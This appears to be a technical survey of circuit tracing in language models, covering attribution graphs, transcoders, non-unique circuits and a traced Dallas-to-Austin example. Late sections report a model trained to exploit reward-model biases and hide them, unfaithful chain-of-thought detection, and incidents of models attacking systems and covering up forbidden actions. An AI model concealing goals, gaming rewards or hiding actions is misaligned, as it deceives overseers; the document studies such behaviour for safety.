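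Researchers can answer some questions without a better dictionary. They could run the model on both the scrambled request and the same request in normal spelling, then copy activations from one run into the other. This would show which tokens and layers carry the information behind the refusal, but not which concepts they represent. Removing an error node's vector from the original model would show whether the vector matters, but not what it contains.

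### Suppressed units

An output can also depend on a unit that is not active. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and that features for familiar names and for questions with known answers suppress them. The model may answer a question about Michael Jordan partly because his name has suppressed these features. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive.

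A standard attribution graph omits inactive features because an edge's weight is the source's activation times a fixed factor, which makes every edge out of an inactive feature zero. Suppose other features add 2 to the input of a "can't answer" feature and a famous name subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the ReLU sets the activation to 0. If an unfamiliar name subtracts only 0.5, the total is 1.5 and the feature becomes active. The graph for the famous name would show how the name promotes the answer, but not that it also prevents a refusal.

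The graph does not show that such a feature is missing. An ablation experiment may give a clue if removing a unit changes the output far more than the unit's influence predicts, or activates features that were not in the graph. Because nobody can inspect tens of millions of inactive features, Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching systematically for those that a single ablation would activate.

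In practice, they compared pairs of prompts with known and unknown names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Batkin", and looked for features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. They could then add the inactive features to the graph and trace what had suppressed them. *DifFRACT* explains that tracing should start from the feature's input before the ReLU, which still contains all the contributions when the activation is zero. In the example, tracing from there would show the −3 from the famous name.

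Comparing prompts works only if the researcher already has some idea of what might be missing. Two prompts that differ in how famous a name is can reveal features that respond to familiarity, but probably not a suppressed feature that responds to the topic or language. Looking at connections across many prompts can also miss suppression, because researchers often discard connections between features that are never active together, and a feature that always suppresses another is never active with it.

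### Merged steps

Cross-layer transcoders create a different kind of gap because one feature can stand for several steps in the original model. In the earlier Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, but the cross-layer graph omitted it.

The training penalty favours this kind of merging. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each feature by an amount that depends on its activation, a, and on the length of all its output vectors joined together:

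penalty = λ tanh(c ‖W_dec‖ a)

where λ and c are constants. Suppose the activation is 1 and a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The joined vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write to one layer have a combined length of 4. While the penalties are small, they are roughly proportional to length, so the single feature costs half as much. At larger values the tanh function levels off and the advantage grows.

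An early feature can replace later steps only if it has enough information to predict their results. The word "Copenhagen" is enough to predict "Denmark", so one early feature can easily represent both. If a later step depends on information that attention brings from another token, an early feature usually can't predict the result, and the dictionary needs a later feature. The risk that a trace will omit steps is therefore probably greatest for long chains of computation at a single token.

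Merging changes what the graph predicts. If Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, suppressing Denmark in the original model should weaken the later Copenhagen features, but the merged graph predicts no such effect. When an early feature connects directly to a late result that seems to require an intermediate step, there is reason to suspect that the graph is missing that step. A researcher can build a per-layer graph to find candidates for it.

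The per-layer graph may not be the correct one. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the activations, replacement models built from the two kinds of transcoder predicted the direction of the resulting changes about equally well. The per-layer version's errors were smaller one layer later but grew slightly faster after that. If the two graphs differ, the researcher should ablate the step in question in the original model.

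Transcoders can also hide a simple structure by dividing it into many features. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues gives addition as an example. Other researchers found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of numbers. A graph for 57 + 39 may describe that sum correctly, but it doesn't directly show the general method, so researchers have to study many related prompts together to find it.

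### Answers longer than one token

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model writes "Dallas is in Texas" and then "Austin". A graph for "Austin" may lead back to the word "Texas" and stop there, as if the user had written it. Explaining why the model wrote "Texas" requires another graph.

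Tracing a whole answer is difficult partly because of the amount of computation. A transformer's later tokens can't affect its earlier ones, so the edges among earlier features are the same whichever later token the researcher traces, and the researcher can calculate them once for the whole answer. But each output token still needs its own pruned graph. Also, no linear edge connects a logit to the token the model then selects.

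Some methods divide the text into larger pieces. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph for each step of written reasoning, using the path search of Dunefsky and colleagues, and uses the graphs to check the reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines the results into a compact graph for each sentence. It aims to detect written reasoning that does not match the model's internal computation. Selecting tokens keeps the graphs manageable, but the result depends on which tokens are selected.

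Other methods follow influence from one written token to another. *GraphGhost* (2025) combines the dependencies between tokens along a chain of reasoning, then looks for patterns that recur across many examples. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, which scores a whole span of output and passes the credit given to intermediate tokens back to their own sources for a limited number of steps.

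In the Dallas example, suppose "Austin" gets 70 per cent of its attribution from the written word "Texas" and 30 per cent directly from "Dallas" in the question. If "Texas" in turn gets 90 per cent from "Dallas", the total for "Dallas" is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.93. A trace that stopped at the written text would give "Dallas" only 0.30.

This total differs from a causal effect because the model either writes a token or doesn't. If weakening the contribution from "Dallas" lowers the logit of "Texas" but leaves it the highest logit, a model that always picks the top token will still write "Texas", and the change won't affect the rest of the answer through that word. If another token's logit becomes the highest, everything after it may change. To test a trace that passes through written text, the researcher therefore has to make the change and let the model write the rest of the answer again.

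The problem also arises in image generators. Each graph in *DifFRACT* explains one feature at one position and one step of the generation process, not a whole image. A graph takes about 40 minutes to compute on an Nvidia H100 chip, and the researchers built about 150 for their case studies, which adds up to roughly 100 hours of computation.

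## When several short explanations fit the same output

Two traces of the same output can contain different units and still pass the same tests. A search that returns only one trace doesn't show the others, so it's worth asking how often other explanations exist and what they mean.

### Identifiability in small networks

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense, meaning that only one explanation passes the standard tests. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned XOR.

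They looked for explanations in two ways. In the first, they ran every subnetwork by itself and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per subnetwork, or about 45,500 in total. There are so many partly because a neuron's activations can be divided at different points. If a neuron's value is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on, a cut-off of 0.3 makes it an OR gate and a cut-off of 0.7 makes it an AND gate.

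The second way was to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that matched its intermediate steps, even when the researchers changed the neurons' values. They tried two ways of building XOR from simpler gates. Both fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 possible placements in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem, and neither did choosing the smallest interpretation. Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra node should rule out an entirely different interpretation.

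XOR has only four distinct inputs, which gives few chances to tell explanations apart, so these counts may not carry over to language models. But there are at least three ways to interpret such a result, and they make different predictions:

- The explanations are unreliable. In that case, they should make conflicting claims about the model that no further experiment can settle.
- The model is redundant, and each explanation describes a real route to the answer. Several routes should then be active in an ordinary run, or one should take over when another fails.
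- The description is too fine. Circuits should then vary almost as much between repeated runs as between different conditions, and each should work in place of the others.

### Alternative routes to the same answer

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for alternative routes in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and asked which layers have to process the name before the model can answer "German". They fed the name's embedding directly into the latest layer that still led to the right answer. In the skipped layers, they replaced the name's activations with those from a prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". They then repeated the step from that layer, skipping ahead each time, until the name needed no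 more processing.

They ran the search twice for each prompt. The first had to finish by the layer after which the name normally needs no more processing (on average, layer 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen). The second had no limit and found a different path for 80.1 per cent of the facts in Llama and 82.7 per cent in Qwen. In Llama, these alternative paths had an average length of 9.5, compared with 5.9 for the first search, and ended on average at layer 13.9. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the start of one path to the end of the other also worked.

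This shows that later layers can perform the computation, but Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use them this way in an ordinary run. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the experiment. When the skipped layers received the name's own representation from the path instead of Bill Gates's, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7.

Tsui and colleagues set out to find a whole family of irreducible circuits, meaning circuits with no unnecessary units. They train a policy, a network that proposes circuits in batches, and a test accepts or rejects each one. If adding units never breaks a working circuit, an accepted circuit guarantees that every larger circuit containing it also works. The reward for an accepted circuit S is

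reward(S) = P(a random set contains S but no other accepted circuit in the batch)

where the random set includes each unit with probability 0.7. In the earlier example, unit A is enough by itself and B and C are enough together. Suppose the policy proposes {A}, {A, B} and {B, C}. {A} gets credit for sets that contain A but not B, so its reward is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. {B, C} gets credit for sets that contain B and C but not A, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. {A, B} gets nothing, because every set that contains it also contains {A}. The policy therefore learns to propose both irreducible circuits, whereas a penalty on size would favour only {A}.

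On logic problems with an average of 18.1 irreducible answers, this method found an average of 12.1, while a standard method with a size penalty found 1.3. In Qwen3 1.7B, which has 476 heads and MLPs, it found an average of 8.9 circuits per subject across ten exam subjects. For one subject, it found 14 circuits that together used 189 different components, only seven of which appeared in all 14.

Some of this variety probably comes from overfitting to the prompts. To pass the test, a circuit had to close at least 80 per cent of the gap between the fully ablated model and the intact one. On new questions, the circuits closed only 38 per cent of the gap. The single circuit that ACDC found for each subject did little better, at 42 per cent.

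In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that models normally have many circuits for one task, and that these are not just backups. They learned edge masks for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2, with a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. This gave two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each favored the right name every time when all other edges were set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 edges, though random selection would have given an overlap of about 46. The researchers also found a circuit with just three edges, and could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

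However, their own figures suggest that the two large circuits are not independent routes in the intact model. Removing the first circuit left 1,193 of the second circuit's edges in place, but accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about the level of guessing. The search had favoured circuits whose removal has this effect. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the thousands of edges outside both circuits interfere with the second one. A subgraph that produces the answer with everything else off may therefore fail to produce it when the rest of the model is running.

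The number of alternative circuits makes the case for redundancy in ordinary runs look stronger than it is. The claim that models have spare capacity is better supported, and it fits the earlier evidence of backup heads.

### Different edges, same mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different edges work differently. In their main task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and has to predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition, each time on a fresh sample of tokens, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

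In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits came from the sampling and the search, not from the frequency of the words. Circuits for different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 37 per cent, measured as shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit, which at first made them seem specialised. But repeated runs on the same band had an overlap of only 38.5 per cent.

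The researchers then tested the edges that ACDC had found for only one band. They added each band's edges to those common to all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. The average gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the band the edges came from. They also copied the internal state at the final token from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94 per cent of the time.

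A test that never finds a difference would give the same result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue token and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and the circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for repeated runs on the same rule.

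This is good evidence that much of the variation comes from describing the mechanism edge by edge. A description by role was much more stable. The task depends on induction heads, which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. In the largest model, 25 heads did this, and all of them were in the part common to every condition. In a smaller test on subject-verb agreement, circuits with different edges also worked on one another's data. But when ACDC keeps an edge, it keeps it at every token position, so the experiment could miss two mechanisms that use the same edge at different positions. It could also miss differences between features inside a head or MLP.

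### The cost of a coarser description

Using larger units is an obvious remedy when small ones vary too much, but Li and Subramani show that it has a drawback. On six tasks in five models, they measured consistency, which is the overlap reported earlier between a prompt's circuit and its task's circuit. They also measured specificity, which is the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. The table shows median consistency and average specificity for two scoring methods.

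| Unit | Scoring method | Consistency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Mostly the same MLPs appear in every task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which mainly attended to the token that marks the beginning of the text. In a preliminary test in Gemma 2 2B, learned features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

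In one exception, ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on other tasks, so some larger units are specific to a task. In another, ablating the neuron circuit for the "Mary and John" task left accuracy on that task unchanged.

The scoring method can also affect which circuit is found more than the task does. With heads and MLPs as units, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23 per cent on average. Integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent.

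These results don't rule out a coarser description, but they suggest grouping units by role instead of by their place in the architecture. Groups like those in ADAG might recur across prompts even when their individual neurons do not, though Li and Subramani did not test this.

### Several mechanisms within one task

Circuits can also differ because the model actually handles some prompts differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first showed that a standard search can miss this difference. They mixed addition problems with prompts that list which object is in each box and then ask what one box holds. They then searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B for the mixed set. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits that contain 5 per cent of the model's edges.

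| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mix of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts is mostly a combination of two circuits, even though it looks like a good explanation of both tasks. Fifteen per cent of its edges appeared only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the boxes circuit and 28 per cent in both. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit represents a single mechanism.

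They then compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as "Mary and John" sentences with two or three people, across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in seven, neither did. For example, one Qwen model's circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

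The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 pairs that failed in only one direction are harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain most of the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw the same pattern in their largest Pythia model, where circuits for rarer words scored 92 per cent on common words, while circuits for common words scored 72 per cent on rarer ones. Yet other tests found no separate mechanisms in that model. Overlap alone is a weak predictor of transfer. Median overlap was 54 per cent for pairs that transferred both ways, 55 per cent for one-way pairs and 45 per cent for pairs that failed both ways.

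To avoid mixing mechanisms, Rai and colleagues score every edge on every prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and then find a circuit for each cluster. For all seven pairs that failed in both directions, the clusters largely separated the two variants. In four of the seven, the circuits from different clusters also clearly covered different variants. But for the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than a random split, so a cluster may not correspond to a single mechanism.

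### What a non-unique explanation can support

The pessimistic view is right that passing the usual tests doesn't make a circuit *the* mechanism, even if it is the smallest circuit that passes. But explanations that fit the same output often predict different results from interventions, as {A} and {B, C} do for ablating A, and experiments can then decide between them.

Both {A} and {B, C} are correct descriptions of what is sufficient. The complete answer is "A, or B and C together", which is unique because a fixed test of sufficiency determines the full list of irreducible circuits. But nobody can produce that list for a large model, and each circuit on it may still have several interpretations.

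Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations matters less if the goal is to predict or control the model, since any explanation that does so will serve. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different things but make the same predictions. For someone who wants to know how the model works, they recommend stricter standards that require an explanation to account for all of the model's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out.

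### Reporting more than one explanation

A single run can't show which parts of a circuit are stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs on fresh samples of prompts, and at least five for models with a billion or more parameters. Varying the random seed, the pruning threshold and the scoring method also helps. For an attribution graph of one prompt, repeating the same calculation gives the same graph, so the variation has to come from rewording the prompt, changing the thresholds or using another dictionary. These checks can take a lot of compute; the ACDC experiments on token frequency took about 736 GPU-hours.

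The units common to all runs are the safest to name, but they usually do not form a working explanation. {A} and {B, C}, for example, share no units. In the largest Pythia model, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy, while the edges found in at least three recovered nearly all of it. A report should therefore give the share of runs in which each unit appeared, and test the units found in most runs as a circuit on their own.

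That test should keep only the chosen edges. Many studies also keep every other outgoing connection of any unit in the circuit. In the Pythia models, doing this raised the accuracy of the common edges by 22 to 85 percentage points.

If the runs give different circuits, the researcher should test each circuit on the others' prompts before describing them as different mechanisms. If the circuits work equally well, the report can describe their common role and list the interchangeable units. If they fail on one another's prompts, the report should present them separately and state which prompts each one covers. If two circuits explain the same prompts but imply different effects of an ablation, the researcher should run that ablation on the original model next.

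## One question traced in two models

Researchers have traced how two models answer the question "Which city is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" A model could work out the answer, Austin, in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers traced the computation through learned features in one model and through neurons in the other.

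### Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". The researchers traced that token back through the features of their 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder and pruned the graph. They then read texts that activate the remaining features and grouped the features by hand. The main paths were

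Dallas → Texas → say Austin → "Austin"

capital → say a capital → say Austin → "Austin"

The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups also connect directly to the output. The "Dallas" features connect directly to the "say Austin" features, skipping "Texas", as they would if the model had memorised the link. The graph therefore contains both the two-step route and the direct one.

The group names describe what the features do on this prompt. One of the "Texas" features responds to text about the state's law and government, which has little to do with the question. The full graph also has a feature in a late layer that makes "Austin" less likely just when the model is about to produce it. Lindsey and colleagues often see such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence.

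To test the paths, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model by setting the features to negative multiples of their normal values. They had fixed the groups and labels before seeing any results. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give completions that were not capitals.

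The researchers also swapped one state for another. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt gave a similar graph, with "California" and "say Sacramento" groups. When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than inhibition alone, because the trace predicts that particular wrong answer, and a model that was merely disturbed could have given many others. Swapping in places that are not US states took stronger interventions. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this is because those features fit less naturally into the mechanism.

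The swap doesn't show how much the shortcut matters. "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so its direct connection presumably still favoured "Austin", but a strong enough "California" signal would outweigh that connection whatever its size. A more direct test would inhibit the "Dallas" features while holding the "Texas" features at their normal values. Any fall in the logit of "Austin" would then have to come through routes that bypass "Texas".

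### The same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct

Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the question as a user message and began the model's reply with "Answer:". They wrote 50 questions of this kind. As in ADAG, they used RelP to trace the sum of the five highest logits and kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5 per cent of that sum. They also removed 12 neurons that appeared at many token positions in every dataset they traced.

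For Dallas, this left 257 neurons. Adding their shares does not give the percentage explained, because every neuron on a path gets credit for what passes along it. The 0.5 per cent threshold also excludes neurons with negative scores. A neuron that suppresses "Austin", like the late feature in Claude, would enter the graph only if it raised the other four logits by more than it lowered the logit for "Austin".

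In an earlier project, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and the researchers kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. Arora and colleagues used these descriptions to choose the 23 neurons in their six groups. The model they studied has layers numbered 0 to 31.

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | One specific to English, one multilingual, one for Washington, D.C. |
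| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | One specific to English, one multilingual, one for statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | One mainly for Houston, one for various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | All mention the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | One for words ending in "un" |

The groups match the categories in the Claude study. Arora and colleagues call this striking because both the model and the units are different, but the match is less surprising given that they knew the categories when they chose 23 neurons out of 257. The order of the layers provides some independent support, since the "Dallas" neurons come before the "Texas" ones and "say Austin" comes last, as the two-step route requires.

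They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group left the top answer unchanged.

Negative multipliers mean something different for neurons than for transcoder features. A neuron in this model can be negative in ordinary use, and its positive and negative activations often correspond to unrelated things, so each sign has its own description. In their study of verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that is positive for the English pronoun "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Reversing a neuron can therefore add a new signal as well as remove the old one.

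The test of the single "say a capital" neuron avoids this problem because Arora and colleagues scaled the neuron only from 0 to 2 times its normal value and never reversed it. This scaling changed the answer in most of the 50 questions. When the model named the state instead of the capital, it had apparently identified the state but lost the step from the state to its capital.

### Comparing the two traces

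| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Units to choose from | 30 million learned features | About 459,000 neurons |
| Preparation | Training a transcoder | None for the trace; existing descriptions for the labels |
| Grouping | By hand | By hand |
| Output traced | "Austin" | Sum of the five highest logits |
| Measured after an intervention | Other groups and the answer | The answer |
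| Most demanding test | Replacing "Texas" with "California" gives "Sacramento" | One neuron changes the answer in most of 50 questions |

Both explanations have about six groups, so they are about equally short. They are also incomplete in similar ways, since each method freezes the attention weights and each summary leaves out most of its graph. In Llama, the six groups leave out 234 of the 257 neurons.

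The Claude trace has better evidence for the order of the steps because its tests measured effects on the intermediate groups. The intervention method guarantees some of those effects, as described earlier, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's answer. In Llama, the group tests measured only the answer, which could change whether "Dallas" feeds "Texas" or the two groups act separately.

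The Llama trace provides better evidence that a unit keeps its role across prompts, because the researchers tested the same neuron on 50 questions. It also has no reconstruction error, and anyone can repeat the work because the model's weights are public.

Choosing neurons by their descriptions is the weakest part of the Llama study, as its results on addition show. One neuron rarely contributes unless the last digit of a sum is 7. If we pick one sum that ends in 7 and one that doesn't, the neuron's attribution score is higher for the first in 99 per cent of cases. But its description mentions years in texts about US presidents and historical timelines. Someone looking for arithmetic neurons by description would probably miss it, and the 234 ungrouped neurons in the Dallas trace could include similar cases.

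A label that predicts a group's behaviour well doesn't show that the group matters either. When Arora and colleagues tested ADAG's labels on hand-made groups for this question, the input-side label for "state" had the highest correlation, at 0.93 for the human version and 0.98 for the model's. But "state" was the only group in the earlier study that did not change the answer. The labels for "say Austin", a group that did change it, scored only 0.67 and 0.44.

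Neuron descriptions may be getting better. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model after running experiments on them. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

### How often tracing works, and what it costs

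The Dallas question is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that this figure is hard to determine precisely, that their published cases are a biased sample, and that even those cases cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The success rate of a quarter is not a reliable estimate for arbitrary text, because the researchers chose the prompts, presumably with some idea of what might be traceable, and judged for themselves whether a graph was satisfying. The estimate also dates from March 2025 and describes one team's experience with cross-layer transcoders. The Llama study reports selected tasks and gives no comparable figure for neuron graphs.

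Open tools have removed much of the computing that users must do themselves to trace supported models. *circuit-tracer* computes the attribution graph for a model that already has trained transcoders, displays it in a browser for annotation, and lets the user set features to new values to see how the output changes. According to Anthropic, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built the library while they were research fellows there. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, lets visitors generate graphs online, so they can run a first trace without their own graphics chip.

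For a model without public transcoders, training the dictionary still takes the most compute. Neuron tracing doesn't need this training, though Arora and colleagues say their code uses the hardware inefficiently because it computes many gradients one after another.

After that, most of the work is people reading features. Patel and colleagues give one to two hours for annotating a full graph, not including the time to design and run interventions. ADAG replaces most of the reading with calls to language models. It uses two fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models to write and test descriptions of what activates a group, Claude Haiku 4.5 to describe the group's effect on the output, and Claude Opus 4.6 to combine the two descriptions. A person still has to decide whether the result makes sense.

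### Planning, hidden goals and reasoning errors

Researchers have used traces to find intermediate steps that don't appear in a model's text. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a couplet whose lines end in "grab it" and "rabbit". They traced "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". They had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word.

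Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The same kind of intervention at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks features for some of the words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studied models of different sizes and found more planning in larger ones.

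A more practical use of tracing is to find a goal that a model conceals. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. These biases included giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to political discussions that include advice to vote. Training had also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal them when asked.

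One feature represented the idea of reward-model biases. It was active on all 100 short messages that the researchers formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one of the same messages without that formatting. They then traced particular answers:

- After a list of law schools, the model changed the subject. It told the user to call the emergency number 9-1-1 in 42 per cent of samples and to vote in 56 per cent. Inhibiting the bias features reduced these figures to 6 and 0 per cent.
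- After writing a poem, the model often added a second poem about the task. Inhibiting the features cut the probability of this from about 48 to 12 per cent.
- Asked for the best ingredient for soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph showed only a weak path from the bias features and several stronger ones from ordinary cooking features. Training seems to have built a separate habit of recommending chocolate, though reversing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

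The soup example is a good argument for tracing because the hidden goal would have seemed to explain the answer from the intervention alone, but the graph showed a larger cause. However, the researchers already knew how the model had been trained and what biases to look for, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation.

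*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao et al., 2025) predicts errors in written reasoning from the structure of each step's graph, without anyone having to interpret the graph. This could make tracing useful on prompts where a person would find the graph unsatisfying, though predicting that a step is wrong doesn't by itself explain the mistake.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

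The team behind the Claude traces has since moved away from trying to fully explain a model's mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a shift over the previous year towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team will concentrate on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It will also study how models think and generalise at other levels of abstraction.

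One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is the number of recent incidents, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking when it acted and what in the context led to the action.

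Tracing may be poorly suited to those questions, even though they are about causes, because an incident can unfold over many actions and thousands of tokens. An attribution graph explains only one token, and the team estimates that it often does so unsatisfactorily. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations in its monitoring, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

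Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for making AI go well. These decisions by two leading teams are evidence about how much work full explanations take and how useful they are, but they don't show whether a tested trace such as the Dallas one is correct.

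Researchers can look for the same intermediate steps with much less work using some newer tools. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at each layer. It averages the Jacobians from many token positions into one linear map per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version, the J++ lens, recovers intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably. It groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group, and largely ignores the groups that give poor readings.

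On the Dallas prompt, a lens of this kind might show "Texas" in the middle layers without any graph or hand-made groups. It would not show whether the model reached "Austin" through "Texas" or by the shortcut from "Dallas", so an investigator would still need an intervention such as the swap to "California".
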